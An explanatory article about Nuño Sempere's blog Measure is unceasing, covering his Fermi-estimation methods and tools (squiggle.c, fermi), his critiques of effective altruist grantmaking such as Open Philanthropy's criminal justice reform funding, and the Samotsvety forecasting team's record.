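# Nuño Sempere's blog Measure is unceasing: estimation, forecasting and criticism of effective altruism

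## What is Measure is unceasing, and how does its author make estimates?

*Measure is unceasing* is the personal blog of Nuño Sempere, a Spanish forecaster and programmer. Its main subjects are estimation (putting numbers and error bars on things that nobody has measured), forecasting (putting probabilities on future events) and the failings of effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement and set of organisations that try to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Sempere worked for some years at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a non-profit that builds estimation tools. He co-founded the forecasting group Samotsvety. He also co-founded Sentinel, a team that watches for global catastrophes, and is its head of foresight.

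The blog goes back at least to 20 August 2022, the date of Sempere's introduction to Fermi estimates, which break an unknown quantity into factors that one can guess and multiply. *Forecasting*, an overview of his own work, lists the introduction among his longer pieces. Before the blog, his website was mostly a long page of links. Around the end of 2021, these included essays on the EA Forum (effective altruism's main discussion site), Spanish literary criticism, and an R package for labelling chart axes that then had more than 500,000 downloads a month. On the social network Bluesky, Sempere extends the blog's title into a motto: "Measure is unceasing, disagreement is a ladder."

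Posts tend to be short and cover a wide range of subjects. They include a model of the US electoral college simple enough for a reader to replicate, a word-counting program in 42 lines of C, and a notebook that puts values on consumer products. In *Memo on the grain of truth problem*, Sempere (2024) went through five well-known frameworks for thinking about the future of technology and named a detail missing from each. The posts on EA are the angriest. Several concern Open Philanthropy, the largest EA funder (since renamed Coefficient Giving), including its spending on criminal justice reform.

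Much of this would once have gone on the EA Forum. Sempere (2023) says in *Brief thoughts on CEA’s stewardship of the EA Forum* that he had written over 100,000 words there. In April 2023 he complained on the blog that the Forum's moderators had banned people he liked, and later that month he released a stripped-down frontend for reading it. Sempere (2024), in *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism*, a Forum thread pointing readers to his blog, gave further reasons for moving away, including slow pages and pinned posts that push new writing out of sight. He wrote that genuine exchanges under his early research had motivated him, and that he thought these were less likely on a site that steers its readers elsewhere. He also thought that researchers who build an audience on the Forum get more readers at first but less control later, which he called a bad bargain. Posting less there did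 mean losing readers, though. Oliver Habryka, who works on the related forum LessWrong, replied that the EA Forum had about eight times as many active users as it had a few years earlier. Sempere advises other writers to keep their own site and cross-post. He still cross-posts some of his writing, but asks people to comment on the blog.

### The Forecasting Newsletter

Sempere's forecasting newsletter started in early 2020 as a monthly about human judgemental forecasting, according to the EA Forum's reference entry, *Forecasting Newsletter*, by Pablo. An issue typically covers what forecasting platforms and prediction markets are doing, along with Sempere's views on what they ought to be doing. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works roughly as a probability. Sempere publishes the newsletter on Substack and has reposted issues on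 the EA Forum. Some companion pieces, such as a 2022 post that traces the money flowing into forecasting, are on the blog.

In late 2025 the newsletter still focused on the forecasting industry. Issue 11 of that year covered the rush of money into the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, including a $150 million fund for the sector. Issue 12 discussed what feedback, if any, reaches the philanthropists who had been a major source of money for forecasting. In 2026 the newsletter became less formal and less frequent. An essay early in the year urged forecasters to reorient "aggressively" towards AI resilience, and an issue in about April covered the end of Coefficient Giving's forecasting grant programme. The most recent issue, III/2026, came out in about May for paying subscribers. It mixes personal vignettes with Saudi Arabia's rivalry with the United Arab Emirates and cheap Chinese watches.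 Reletter's directory page, *Forecasting*, gives a total of 64 issues, while an unbroken monthly run would have reached more than seventy. Sempere writes in the past tense that he "was reasonably well-known" for the newsletter.

### Base rates, ranges and lognormals

Forecasts in both the blog and the newsletter usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. For a post on whether a startup will succeed, Sempere used US Bureau of Labor Statistics data, in which 30–35% of new companies close before their third year and about half by the fifth. These rates vary little between most industries, which makes them a reliable starting point. The forecaster then adjusts the estimate up or down based on what they know about the particular company.

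When the record is nearly empty, Laplace's rule of succession can still give an estimate: after *s* occurrences and *f* non-occurrences, the chance of an occurrence next time is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). Ten years without an event give a chance of 1/12, about 8%, for the eleventh, where a naive count would give zero. The rule is crude, and in January 2023 Sempere described an experiment to test how it performs in practice. A record can also mislead because only survivors can read it. In one post, Sempere imagines a dinosaur astronomer who has seen only small meteorites. A big one would have killed every astronomer, so survivors will have seen only small ones however common the big ones are. Sempere argues that the astronomer can still learn something from the sequence.

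Many quantities have no record at all, and for these he writes down a 90% interval: a range that he thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The interval needs a shape before anyone can calculate with it. His default is the lognormal distribution, a skewed distribution of positive numbers whose logarithm follows a bell curve. It suits quantities that cannot go below zero and that one might easily misjudge by a factor of three in either direction. The conversion takes two lines:

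log-mean = (ln low + ln high) / 2

log-sd = (ln high − ln low) / 3.29

The constant comes from the bell curve. 90% of the curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so the whole interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. For the range "2 to 10", the log-mean is 1.50 and the log-sd is 0.49. The median is e raised to the log-mean, about 4.47. The mean is e raised to (log-mean + log-sd²/2), about 5.04, which is higher than the median because the long right-hand tail raises it.

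Lognormals are also easy to multiply. The product of two independent lognormals is another lognormal. Its log-mean is the sum of their log-means, and its squared log-sd is the sum of their squared log-sds. Sempere (2024), in *A minimalist calculator for fermi estimation*, multiplies a range of 5 million to 12 million by one of 0.002 to 0.01. These could be the number of people in a large city and the fraction who own a piano. Multiplying the ends together would give 10,000 to 120,000. The correct 90% interval is narrower, about 13,900 to 86,600, because the two factors are unlikely to both be at their low ends or both at their high ends. If whatever makes one guess too low also makes the other too low, the factors aren't independent and the true interval is wider than the formula gives.

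Sempere measures some factors himself. When he needed the chance that an asteroid or a volcano would hit a very urban area, he ran a script over Wikipedia's list of cities with more than a million inhabitants, added up their areas, corrected the errors by hand and got roughly 0.3% of the Earth's surface. He expected this to be quicker than using the existing literature and to fit his problem better.

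### QURI, Metaforecast and Squiggle

Sempere went on to do this work professionally at QURI. One product was Metaforecast, which he calls a search engine for probabilities. It collects forecasts from many platforms, so users can look up forecasts of an event in one place and see whether the platforms agree. A later update improved the search and added more platforms.

The other was Squiggle, QURI's small programming language, in which users write quantities as ranges and the computer treats them as probability distributions. A user can write "8.1M to 8.4M" for the population of New York, multiply it by other ranges and get a distribution back. QURI opened an early version to the public in 2022 and warned that it probably contained mathematical bugs. Sempere did a good deal of work around the language, including prizes for people who used it and models of his own. He also used QURI's tools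 to estimate relative values, comparing the worth of each item on a list with that of every other item instead of scoring charities in a fixed unit. In May 2023 he applied this approach to the suffering of fish, chickens, pigs and cows, then extended it to animal charities.

By July 2023 Sempere had left. He described his years on ambitious value estimation as a bet that "flopped in comparison to what it could have been". The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that had been using some of QURI's tools, no longer existed after the crypto exchange behind it collapsed, and Open Philanthropy showed little interest in estimating everything. He thought his mistake was doing work whose value depended on other people's decisions. He had made the same mistake before, when he designed a randomised trial for a rationality camp called ESPR. Some students were randomised, but nobody collected data on them before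 and after.

### Smaller tools

Sempere's objection to Squiggle itself was technical. If *a* is "1 to 10", *b* is 2 × *a*, and *c* is *b*/*a*, then *c* could be exactly 2, or it could be twice the ratio of two separate draws from the same range, which can vary widely. In *squiggle.c*, a post from August 2023, he pointed out that a reader of the Squiggle code cannot tell which is meant. He thought the language hid too much of its inner workings to keep the interface simple, and had accumulated bugs as a result.

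He had already been looking for something else. Sempere (2022), in *Time to BOTEC*, began a side project on 30 November of that year in which he wrote one small estimate in many programming languages and timed each version. (BOTEC stands for "back-of-the-envelope calculation".) All versions use Monte Carlo sampling: the computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, works out the answer, repeats this a million times and summarises the results. These are some of the timings that Sempere, in *Time to BOTEC*, gives in a later version:

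| Language or tool | Time for a million samples | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| C | 6.2 ms | 252 |
| squiggle.c | 7.2 ms | 29 |
| Go | 21.2 ms | 150 |
| Python with numpy | 118 ms | 48 |
| Squiggle | 384 ms | 14 |
| Squigglepy (Squiggle for Python) | 1,542 ms | 18 |
| R | 4,494 ms | 49 |
| Plain Python | 11,909 ms | 56 |

The line counts for Squiggle, Squigglepy and squiggle.c leave out the libraries. Sempere trusts the times to within a factor of about two and does not think the comparison is fair to the languages, since he is better at some of them and put more work into those. For example, his first C version took about 0.4 seconds, roughly the same as Squiggle, and became fast only after he and Jorge Sierra optimised it. Squiggle's 384 milliseconds is a short wait, but he was interested in speed for models a hundred or a thousand times more complicated.

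squiggle.c grew out of that C code. It is a library of less than 700 lines with a core of under 230, and the size is deliberate: Sempere, in *squiggle.c*, wanted something that he and others could read through and fully understand. Its building block is the sampler, a function that takes a random seed and returns one number. The user combines samplers into a model, calls the model many times and summarises the results. To draw from "2 to 10", the code in Sempere's *squiggle.c* generates two random numbers between 0 and 1 and turns them into a draw from a standard bell curve. It then stretches and shifts that draw with the two formulas above, and exponentiates. The ambiguity about *c* goes away, because a user who wants the same *a* twice draws it once and reuses it, and one who wants two separate draws calls the sampler twice.

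His example in the documentation is the same estimate that he timed across languages. Two things must both happen, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, so the chance of both is 0.4. If they do not, the answer is 0. If they do, it is 1 half of the time, "1 to 3" a quarter of the time and "2 to 10" the remaining quarter. The whole is a mixture, a distribution that draws from one of several others according to fixed weights, here 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The program picks a random number between 0 and 1. Below 0.6 it returns 0, between 0.6 and 0.8 it returns 1, between 0.8 and 0.9 it draws from "1 to 3", and above that from "2 to 10". The two ranges have means of about 1.83 and 5.04, so the mean of the mixture is

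0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.83 + 0.1 × 5.04 ≈ 0.89.

The most likely result and the median are both zero. More than half of the mean comes from the last component, which has only a tenth of the weight. Anyone who reports a single number from such a model has to choose among these, because a funder interested in average impact will want the mean, while a forecaster asked what will probably happen will want the median or the most likely result.

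A larger example in the documentation replicates *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a paper on whether humanity is alone in the galaxy. The example combines seven uncertain factors, from the rate of star formation to how long a detectable civilisation lasts, and counts how often their product exceeds one. The guess about how readily life begins is so wide that one standard deviation is a factor of about 5 × 10²¹, so the answer depends largely on that input.

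Very wide ranges also make sampling unreliable, as Sempere warns at some length. He tested the library by drawing between one and ten million samples from each distribution and comparing their mean and standard deviation with the theoretical values. Most of the failures were trivial, off by a bit more than half a percent, but those for extremely wide lognormals were serious. For one with a log-sd of 4.88, whose 90% interval spans a factor of more than nine million, the samples had a mean of about 87,000 when the true value was about 124,000, and a standard deviation some 550 times too small. This happens because half of the distribution's mean comes from values that turn up about once in two million draws, so a run of a million will more often than not contain none of them.

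For a range of "10 to 10,000", already very wide by everyday standards, the mean passed his test and the standard deviation was about 9% too low. He concludes that most practical estimates are safe. For people who care about the far tails, he recommends tools that can do some of the algebra exactly, the first of which is the original Squiggle. He also says the library is mostly for his own use and amusement, and tells people to think carefully before relying on it for anything important, though he uses it for paid consulting.

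In May 2024 Sempere wrote fermi, a terminal calculator, because even squiggle.c was too much for some purposes. At first it only multiplied lognormals. The user types one factor per line, with two numbers standing for a 90% interval, and the program multiplies the factors by default. Later versions added variables, mixtures and beta distributions, which suit fractions because they stay between 0 and 1. Where no exact formula exists for combining two distributions, the program uses samples, 100,000 by default. In *Fermi*, Sempere reports that he makes more small models now that starting one takes no effort. He has used the tool to estimate a Russian man's chance of being drafted and the share of North Korea's calories that Russia supplies.

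Sempere's *A minimalist calculator for fermi estimation* uses the standard example, the number of piano tuners in Chicago. The calculation multiplies 5 to 12 million people by the fraction who own a piano (a beta distribution averaging about 0.5%) and by 30 to 180 minutes per tuning. It then divides by a tuner's working time of 48 to 52 weeks a year, 5 to 6 days a week, 6 to 8 hours a day and 60 minutes an hour. The result is 1.1 to 103.7 tuners, on the unstated assumption that every piano is tuned once a year. A commented version in the same document omits the days per week and gives 5.9 to 568.3 tuners. The later documentation includes the missing line.

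## What has Sempere found wrong with effective altruist grantmaking and institutions?

Sempere (2021) used none of these tools in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, an early evaluation of EA grants. The Long-Term Future Fund pays for work meant to improve the long-run future, including work on AI risk. Ozzie Gooen, who founded QURI, had suggested looking into what became of its grantees. Sempere went through the grants from November 2018 and April 2019. For each, he did a quick search of Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, then judged the outcome against what one might have expected at the time.

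| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations, which is 48% by number and 41% by money. Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40%. He was partly disappointed by that, though he adds that a fund making risky bets should expect many failures. More than a third of the money went to people he could find almost nothing about. When he followed up on some of them, he found work that was unpublished or hard to locate, so a lack of search results was weak evidence of failure. Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do better.

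Sempere published only two of the verdicts. One was on Robert Miles, who received $39,000 and makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's average audience had grown from about 20,000 views to 107,000, but it was still unclear whether the videos produce researchers or donors. Sempere showed the full version only to some of the fund's managers, so outsiders cannot check most of the table. He kept it private because a mistaken public verdict could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. He also left out five grants, worth $195,000, over a perceived conflict of interest.

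### Asking researchers what things are worth

A funder can't tell from a verdict such as "more successful than expected" which of two grants did more good. Sempere next asked people for ratios. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere 2022), six researchers compared 15 pieces of research, from a comment on the EA Forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each spent an hour or two with an app that showed two works at a time and asked how many times more valuable one was. Sempere then chained the answers together to value each work relative to a reference work. Suppose one chain gives a work 60 times the reference work's value, another gives 20 times and a direct comparison gives 25 times. He takes the geometric mean, which is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31.

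The six put the works in a fairly similar order but disagreed about how much more valuable some were than others. Fin Moorhouse's estimates for the most and least valuable works were about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) apart, and Gavin Leech's were more than twelve apart. People also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's comparisons through intermediate works implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, but he answered 33 when he compared the two directly. Sempere had hoped to treat the pooled answers as close to the truth and have forecasters predict them for new projects, but after seeing the results he wanted better methods first. He guessed that EA funders are just as inconsistent, although an hour with an app is poor evidence about people who may spend weeks on a decision. Linch Zhang, one of the six, commented that he had very little intuition for the impact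 of a piece of research unless he had thought about it deeply.

Leech suggested that participants discuss their biggest differences and then answer again. Sempere (2022) tried this with six researchers and nine grants in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*. The participants first used the app. They then filled in a tree of estimates that compared each grant with a reference grant, and the reference grants with a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In many cases, a participant's 90% intervals for the same grant under the two methods did not overlap.

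After an hour's discussion about a month later, the answers were much closer. For a $429,770 grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, all six final intervals overlapped, although one was so wide (0.1 to 1,000) that it would have overlapped with almost any other. Sempere considers the agreement a weak sign of accuracy, since the group may have converged by sharing knowledge or just by giving in to social pressure. The exercise took 20 to 40 hours in all. He estimated that at that rate, the equivalent of half to two full-time workers could cover every EA grant made in a year.

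For important decisions, Sempere recommends modelling the steps by which a grant could do good. His example is GovAI, the Oxford group behind that grant. He gives a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that, if so, it happens in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it in that case. He supposes that GovAI raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. He reports a 0.081% reduction in existential risk, and 0.52% when he replaces the single numbers with ranges. Both figures look like mistakes. Multiplying 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 gives 0.16%, twice his first answer, and his ranges give about 0.05%, a tenth of his second. He likes explicit models because other people can check the steps. Readers can find these apparent mistakes that way, but a researcher's bare opinion that one grant is worth three of another gives them no steps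 to check.

### $200 million for criminal justice reform

Sempere built a similar model for a much larger sum. Open Philanthropy gave about $200 million to criminal justice reform in the US between 2013 and 2021. In 2022, Sempere, in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, estimated what such money buys in QALYs (a QALY is one year of life in full health). Many of the largest grants aimed at changing the whole system, and he found these extremely hard to assess one at a time. He therefore modelled a national campaign, with inputs that he considered optimistic:

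| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| People in US prisons and jails | 1.5 to 2.5 million |
| Reduction in that number | 25% to 75% |
| QALYs gained per year out of prison | 0.2 to 6 |
| Years by which the campaign brings reform forward | 5 to 50 |
| Chance of success | 1% to 10% |
| Share of the effect that would not have happened anyway | 50% to 100% |
| Cost of the campaign | $2 billion to $20 billion |

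The third input can exceed 1 because he allows that a year in prison could be up to five times as bad as a normal year is good. He multiplies the first six inputs to get the number of QALYs, then divides the cost by that number to get the cost per QALY.

That price can be $19,000, $76,000 or $8,200, depending on how one averages, and the lognormal formulas reproduce all three. Dividing the median cost, $6.3 billion, by the median gain, about 325,000 QALYs, gives roughly $19,000. Averaging the cost per QALY across all the simulated cases gives $76,000, the figure Sempere first gave as the average. Dividing the mean cost, $8.1 billion, by the mean gain, about 990,000 QALYs, gives about $8,200.

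Commenters objected to the $76,000 figure because it averaged ratios, which lets cases where the money achieved almost nothing dominate the result. For example, if $1 million is equally likely to buy 10 QALYs or 1,000, the cost per QALY is either $100,000 or $1,000, which averages $50,500. Dividing the $1 million by the average number of QALYs, 505, gives just under $2,000. On 22 June 2022 Sempere added a note accepting that this second method, the ratio of means, was probably better, and advised readers to look at the intervals instead of the means.

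For reform, the interval runs from $1,300 to $290,000 per QALY. For the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, he got $90 to $800, with a ratio of means of $245. His blog sometimes calls these 95% intervals, but the inputs make them 90% intervals, and the Forum copy of Sempere's *Critical Review* labels them correctly. The two ranges do not overlap, which Sempere took as good news for estimation because two very uncertain estimates could still show which cause was better. Taken at face value, his inputs imply less than a 1% chance that reform is the cheaper way to buy a QALY.

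The correction made more difference to his estimate for a single target, closing the Rikers Island jail in New York. His original means were $5,000 per QALY for Rikers and $900 for GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people. The corrected figures are $837 and $690, which are close for models this rough. So his estimates are much stronger evidence against the broad campaign than against the best individual grants, though he said in the comments that few of the grants had as clear a path to impact as the one for Rikers.

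The model leaves out any rise in crime after releases, the money saved on prisons, what freed people would earn and the cost of opposing lobbying. Sempere thought the omission of prison costs and reoffending was among its weakest points, and added both in a rough appendix. That version has an input for the number of offences a person commits before being caught again, but the formula never uses it, so the cost of crime comes out too low. Open Philanthropy had commissioned a long review of the evidence, which mostly concluded that locking up slightly more people does not reduce crime. Sempere gave the review almost no weight when considering systemic reform, because the studies cover small changes over short periods. He also listed his unfamiliarity with the literature as one of the post's main weaknesses.

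Nobody has measured the inputs that matter most. One commenter, who had received Open Philanthropy money, would have guessed a cost of $500 million to $5 billion and a 5–50% chance of success. Those two changes cut the cost per QALY by a factor of twenty, to about $400, which is between the figures for mosquito nets and cash transfers. A commenter from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, said that its charities could expect a 10–50% chance of a policy change for $1–1.5 million. Sempere replied that such charities choose promising changes from a large pool of ideas, while many voters dislike leniency towards criminals.

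Open Philanthropy's own estimate partly supports his case. In a 2020 interview, Chloe Cockburn, who ran the programme, said the funder had estimated its value at about a quarter of that of the top charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, though she thought the true value was higher. Open Philanthropy therefore agreed with Sempere that the programme was worse than those charities, but disagreed about the size of the gap.

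### Why the funding continued

By mid-2019 Open Philanthropy had written publicly that GiveWell's top charities were getting hard to beat. It left criminal justice reform in 2021, and about half of the $200 million went out between those dates. Sempere offered several guesses about the delay. Leaders may have been busy with more valuable things. The programme had begun as a "bet on Chloe", and it is awkward to tell someone that a bet on them has failed. The funder may also have wanted to let grantees down gently, or had private reasons. Staff told him that the explanations that sounded most true for why it entered the field were early cost estimates, the value of learning, and leverage over other people's money and attention. He suspected that the funders' progressive politics had also influenced the decision.

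In *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, Open Philanthropy gave cost-effectiveness as its reason for leaving, the same reason Sempere gives. It also praised the team for influencing the field and attracting other donors, and gave the team's new organisation, Just Impact, about $50 million over three and a half years. Replying to Sempere on the Forum, Open Philanthropy added that sudden exits frighten people. It said that some grantees had turned down larger grants for fear that the funder would change its mind, and that good programme officers want some assurance that their jobs will last.

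Sempere and Open Philanthropy also disagreed about a jump in grants in late 2019, which looked to Sempere like a first round of parting grants. Open Philanthropy explained that it records the full amount of a multi-year grant in the year it makes the grant, and that the programme's budget had stayed at about $25 million a year from 2017 to 2021. Sempere still wondered why so many multi-year grants were made in 2019. The explanation accounts for much of the jump but doesn't change his larger point, since two and a half years at $25 million plus the $50 million for Just Impact still comes to more than $100 million.

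A former member of the team defended the programme as movement building, saying that it had set the agenda for a field that barely existed in 2015 and had hundreds of millions of dollars in outside commitments by 2021, and that it was too early for a verdict. The same commenter objected to Sempere's speculation about people, such as his suggestion that Cockburn's less quantitative approach had led to worse grants. Sempere replied that one cannot judge a programme without judging whoever controls its millions. Another Forum writer agreed that QALYs are a poor measure of a movement but faulted the funder for risking a backlash by spending more on getting people out of jail than on public safety. The movement-building defence may be right, but it includes no figure to compare with $245 per QALY.

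Sempere proposed that funders reward people for pointing out mistakes early. A funder entering a new field could offer a prize for the best case against doing so ("red teaming"), and a larger prize if that case changes its plans. It could also state a probability that a grant will turn out well by some agreed measure and let trusted advisers bet against that probability. Advisers who bet well would gain money and influence. Open Philanthropy's staff already made about one prediction per $1 million moved, but most were about individual grants, whereas the costly decision here was to stay in the field. Sempere noted in 2022 that US law mostly prohibited real-money prediction markets. That obstacle has since shrunk, as the growth of Kalshi and Polymarket shows. He also wanted funders to move money regularly from causes where an extra dollar does less good to those where it does more.

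### Worldview diversification

This last proposal conflicts with worldview diversification, Open Philanthropy's policy for dividing its money. Under this policy, a funder splits its budget between outlooks, such as one that prioritizes people alive today and one that prioritizes future generations, and uses a separate standard for each. Criminal justice reform was part of the global health portfolio, which had a common standard, so in theory the policy did not protect it from comparison with other causes in that portfolio. Sempere had the "weak impression" that the policy had turned into a peace pact between causes and discouraged comparisons anyway.

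In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) considers a funder that gives two causes, green and red, the same budgets every year. In the first year, the funder prefers 10 units of green to 2 of red, and 3 units of red to 5 of green, which implies that one unit of green is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 units of red. The next year, the green projects are worse and the red ones better, which he shows in a diagram. As an illustration, suppose the fixed budgets now make the funder buy 4 units of green when the same money would have bought 6 of red. That implies that a unit of green is worth more than 1.5 units of red, which contradicts the first year. If the funder had instead bought the 5 units of green in the first year and the 6 of red in the second, it would have ended up with 1 more unit of green and 3 more of red for the same money, a Pareto improvement (a change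 that makes something better and nothing worse).

The argument is strongest against budgets that a cause must spend each year. If the green side can save its money for a better year, much of the contradiction goes away, and the Open Philanthropy policy that Sempere quotes did allow saving. He accepts that the real scheme was probably more sophisticated than the one he attacks. Causes could also trade, but he dislikes this because the exchange rate would depend on who bargains best. He wants the funder to decide how much it values each kind of outcome and then spend so that the last dollar is equally valuable in every cause and year.

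Those values are hard to estimate. Sempere says estimation is advanced in global health, just beginning in animal welfare and very rudimentary in speculative work on the long-run future. He thinks better estimates would cost less than $10 million, which is small for a foundation with tens of billions. But in his earlier experiments, researchers contradicted themselves about grants within AI safety alone, and comparing AI safety with chicken welfare is harder. A confident but wrong exchange rate between causes could do more damage than a crude split of funds.

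The funder's original case, still on Coefficient Giving's website, gives other reasons for a split. People with different values would probably agree to some form of it if they did not know which of them would end up rich. Working in many causes also keeps staff ready in case the funder changes its mind. Sempere's argument does not address the point about staff. He can answer the first point by saying that people with different values would also want any change that leaves all of them better off.

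### One large funder

In his 2024 essay *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism*, Sempere extended his criticism from particular grants to the structure of the movement. He guessed that Open Philanthropy directed about 90% of EA money. Open Philanthropy gave $450 million in 2021, while Jaan Tallinn, the other billionaire donor he names, gave $23 million. An organisation with ten employees can hardly plan without the main funder's support.

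He thinks this matters less in global health, where GiveWell publishes estimates and a charity can know roughly what it has to show. In AI safety, nobody has a good method for showing that one research agenda beats another, so funders rely on personal judgement. This gives applicants a reason to get to know the grantmakers, who are few and overworked, and some move to the San Francisco Bay Area to be near them. He argues that hiring more grantmakers would not fix this, because demand for a billionaire's money has no limit and charming applicants would still win. Many people in EA are nerds who do good work but are bad at winning over grantmakers. He suggests keeping grantmakers anonymous, and advises people to build something of their own and be ready to walk away.

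Sempere also says he does not know how anyone is supposed to tell Open Philanthropy that it is making a mistake. Gooen had raised a related problem in a comment on the criminal justice review, saying he found the organisation "very intimidating" to criticise because many potential critics hope for its money. Its staff had nonetheless read a harsher draft and recommended publishing it. Gooen thought a perfectly utilitarian funder would have spent less on criminal justice, but that other smart people might get quite different numbers, and he still thought highly of Open Philanthropy.

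The essay's criticism of AI funding is mostly about double standards. EA leaders warn members about the unilateralist's curse, which is that when many people could each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic will take it even if most think it unwise. Yet Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, put money into Anthropic. Sempere asks whether the rules are different for Open Philanthropy, and points to close personal relationships between its staff and people at the organisations involved. Eric Neyman replied on the Forum that the curse applies only when others have the same option. If a thousand thoughtful people each have a button that would wipe out mosquitoes, the fact that nobody has pressed it is a reason to hesitate, but that reason disappears if only one person has a button. Moskovitz was perhaps the only billionaire in EA when the OpenAI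 grant was on offer. Neyman's reply answers the charge of hypocrisy fairly well, but it leaves open whether the grant was a good idea.

Another of his examples is an $8.5 million grant to the forecasting platform Metaculus. He would have preferred many small experiments. The funder's forecasting programme has since ended.

One of Sempere's complaints about the EA Forum is its cost, which was about $2 million a year. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the Forum, had six to eight people working on it. In the thread under Sempere's post, John Salter divided the cost by 4,000 monthly users and got $500 per user. Habryka thought $50–100 was fairer because he believed most readers never log in, and he pointed out that Facebook earns about $200 a year per US user. Others thought it strange to compare the Forum's costs with Facebook's revenue. Traffic data then showed that about 40% of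 visits came from people who were logged in, which would make the cost nearer $200 per reader. A donor would need to know what the second million dollars adds, which these averages don't show.

JWS, a Forum user, wrote the longest reply to the essay, finding its language hostile and arguing that it blamed EA for the faults of one foundation. JWS wrote that the arguments against factory farming would be just as strong if Moskovitz closed Open Philanthropy tomorrow. JWS also thought many people had learned from the collapse of FTX, whose founder was a major EA donor, to want less single-minded maximising, while Sempere seemed to want more. Sempere answered that he wanted more ambition and measurement in EA but did not believe that more maximising is always better. After another user, Arepo, argued that the criticism misrepresented Sempere, JWS rewrote much of it and agreed that EA's leaders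 do not answer enough to the community. JWS still defined EA as a set of ideas, a definition that Sempere thinks hides what happens to people who join for the ideas and end up working to please one funder.

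## What has Samotsvety forecast about nuclear war and AI, and how far can it be trusted?

Sempere wanted funders to invite bets against their plans and to listen to the people who bet well. He has a good forecasting record himself, most of it earned as part of a team called Samotsvety. The team began when he, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland forecast together on Foretell, a public platform that later became INFER. It grew to about 15 people by inviting forecasters with strong records and sensible comments, mostly from another public platform, Good Judgment Open. Some members joined through social connections, so the group had more effective altruists than it would otherwise have had.

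The team won its first season on the platform, in 2020, with a relative score of −0.912 (lower is better), against −0.062 for the runner-up. In 2021 it scored −3.259, while the next team had −0.889 and a group of "Pro Forecasters" had −0.267, according to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*. The scores build on the Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and what happened. A Brier score cannot exceed 2 on any one question, so a figure like −3.259 must be a total over many questions, and a team that answers more questions can build a bigger lead. The results therefore show that the team was ahead, but not by how much on a typical question. A Vox profile, quoted in Samotsvety's *Media mentions*, found that the four most accurate individual forecasters in INFER's history were all members of the team, and that they were further ahead of fifth place than fifth was of tenth.

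Twelve members also list their Brier scores on Good Judgment Open, which are 18% to 37% lower than the median. This is weaker evidence, because the group recruited many of its members for their records on that site, and some of those records will have been partly due to luck.

The group also publishes some of its failures. In the election-law case *Moore v. Harper*, one member gave an 81% chance that the US Supreme Court would reject a legal theory about state legislatures but overturn the North Carolina ruling at issue. The court rejected the theory and upheld the ruling. In a post-mortem on Samotsvety's blog, the forecaster blamed a poorly chosen base rate and other errors rather than bad luck. *How Not To Predict The Future*, by another member, Hickman, lists trusting one's preconceptions too much as one of the two main ways forecasters go wrong.

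Samotsvety's best-known forecasts are about nuclear war and AI. Its track record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year, as Samotsvety (2023) warned when it published forecasts out to 2100.

### From base rates to a group forecast

There have been almost no nuclear wars, so a forecast can start from Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event in the next year as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) if it happened in *s* of the past *n* years. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and those 81 years give a chance of 1/83, or about 1.2%.

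Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains that the rule assumes trials are independent, the event has the same unknown chance in each, and every chance from 0 to 100% is equally likely before one sees the record. The rule therefore ignores treaties, arsenals and crises, and would give much the same answer in a quiet year as during the Cuban missile crisis. Its answer also depends on where the count begins. Including 1945 gives 2/84, or 2.4%, twice the estimate that excludes it.

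The unit of time can matter too. After one year without an event, counting in years gives a 33% chance of one in the next year, while counting in months gives 48%. After 81 years, the two answers are almost the same. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* warns that the rule does particularly badly when the record is short but there is reason to expect a long wait, and recommends building that knowledge into the estimate.

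Sempere suspected that the rule runs high, and in a 2022 nuclear model he simply halved its answer. Sempere (2023), in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs*, then set up a proper test. He collected 206 unsolved mathematical conjectures from Wikipedia, with the year in which someone first posed each one. The rule gives a conjecture that has stood for *n* years a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of falling in the next. Simulating all 206 gave these 90% intervals for the number solved:

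| Period | Conjectures solved |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 to 16 |
| 5 years | 11 to 24 |
| 10 years | 23 to 40 |

He promised to become more sceptical of the rule if the count fell outside the 99% interval. The three-year check was due in January 2026. The count at the five-year check in 2028 might be high only because AI has sped up mathematics, which the rule cannot account for. One reader also objected that success with conjectures would be little evidence that the rule works for other subjects, since it would give very wrong estimates of how long people live.

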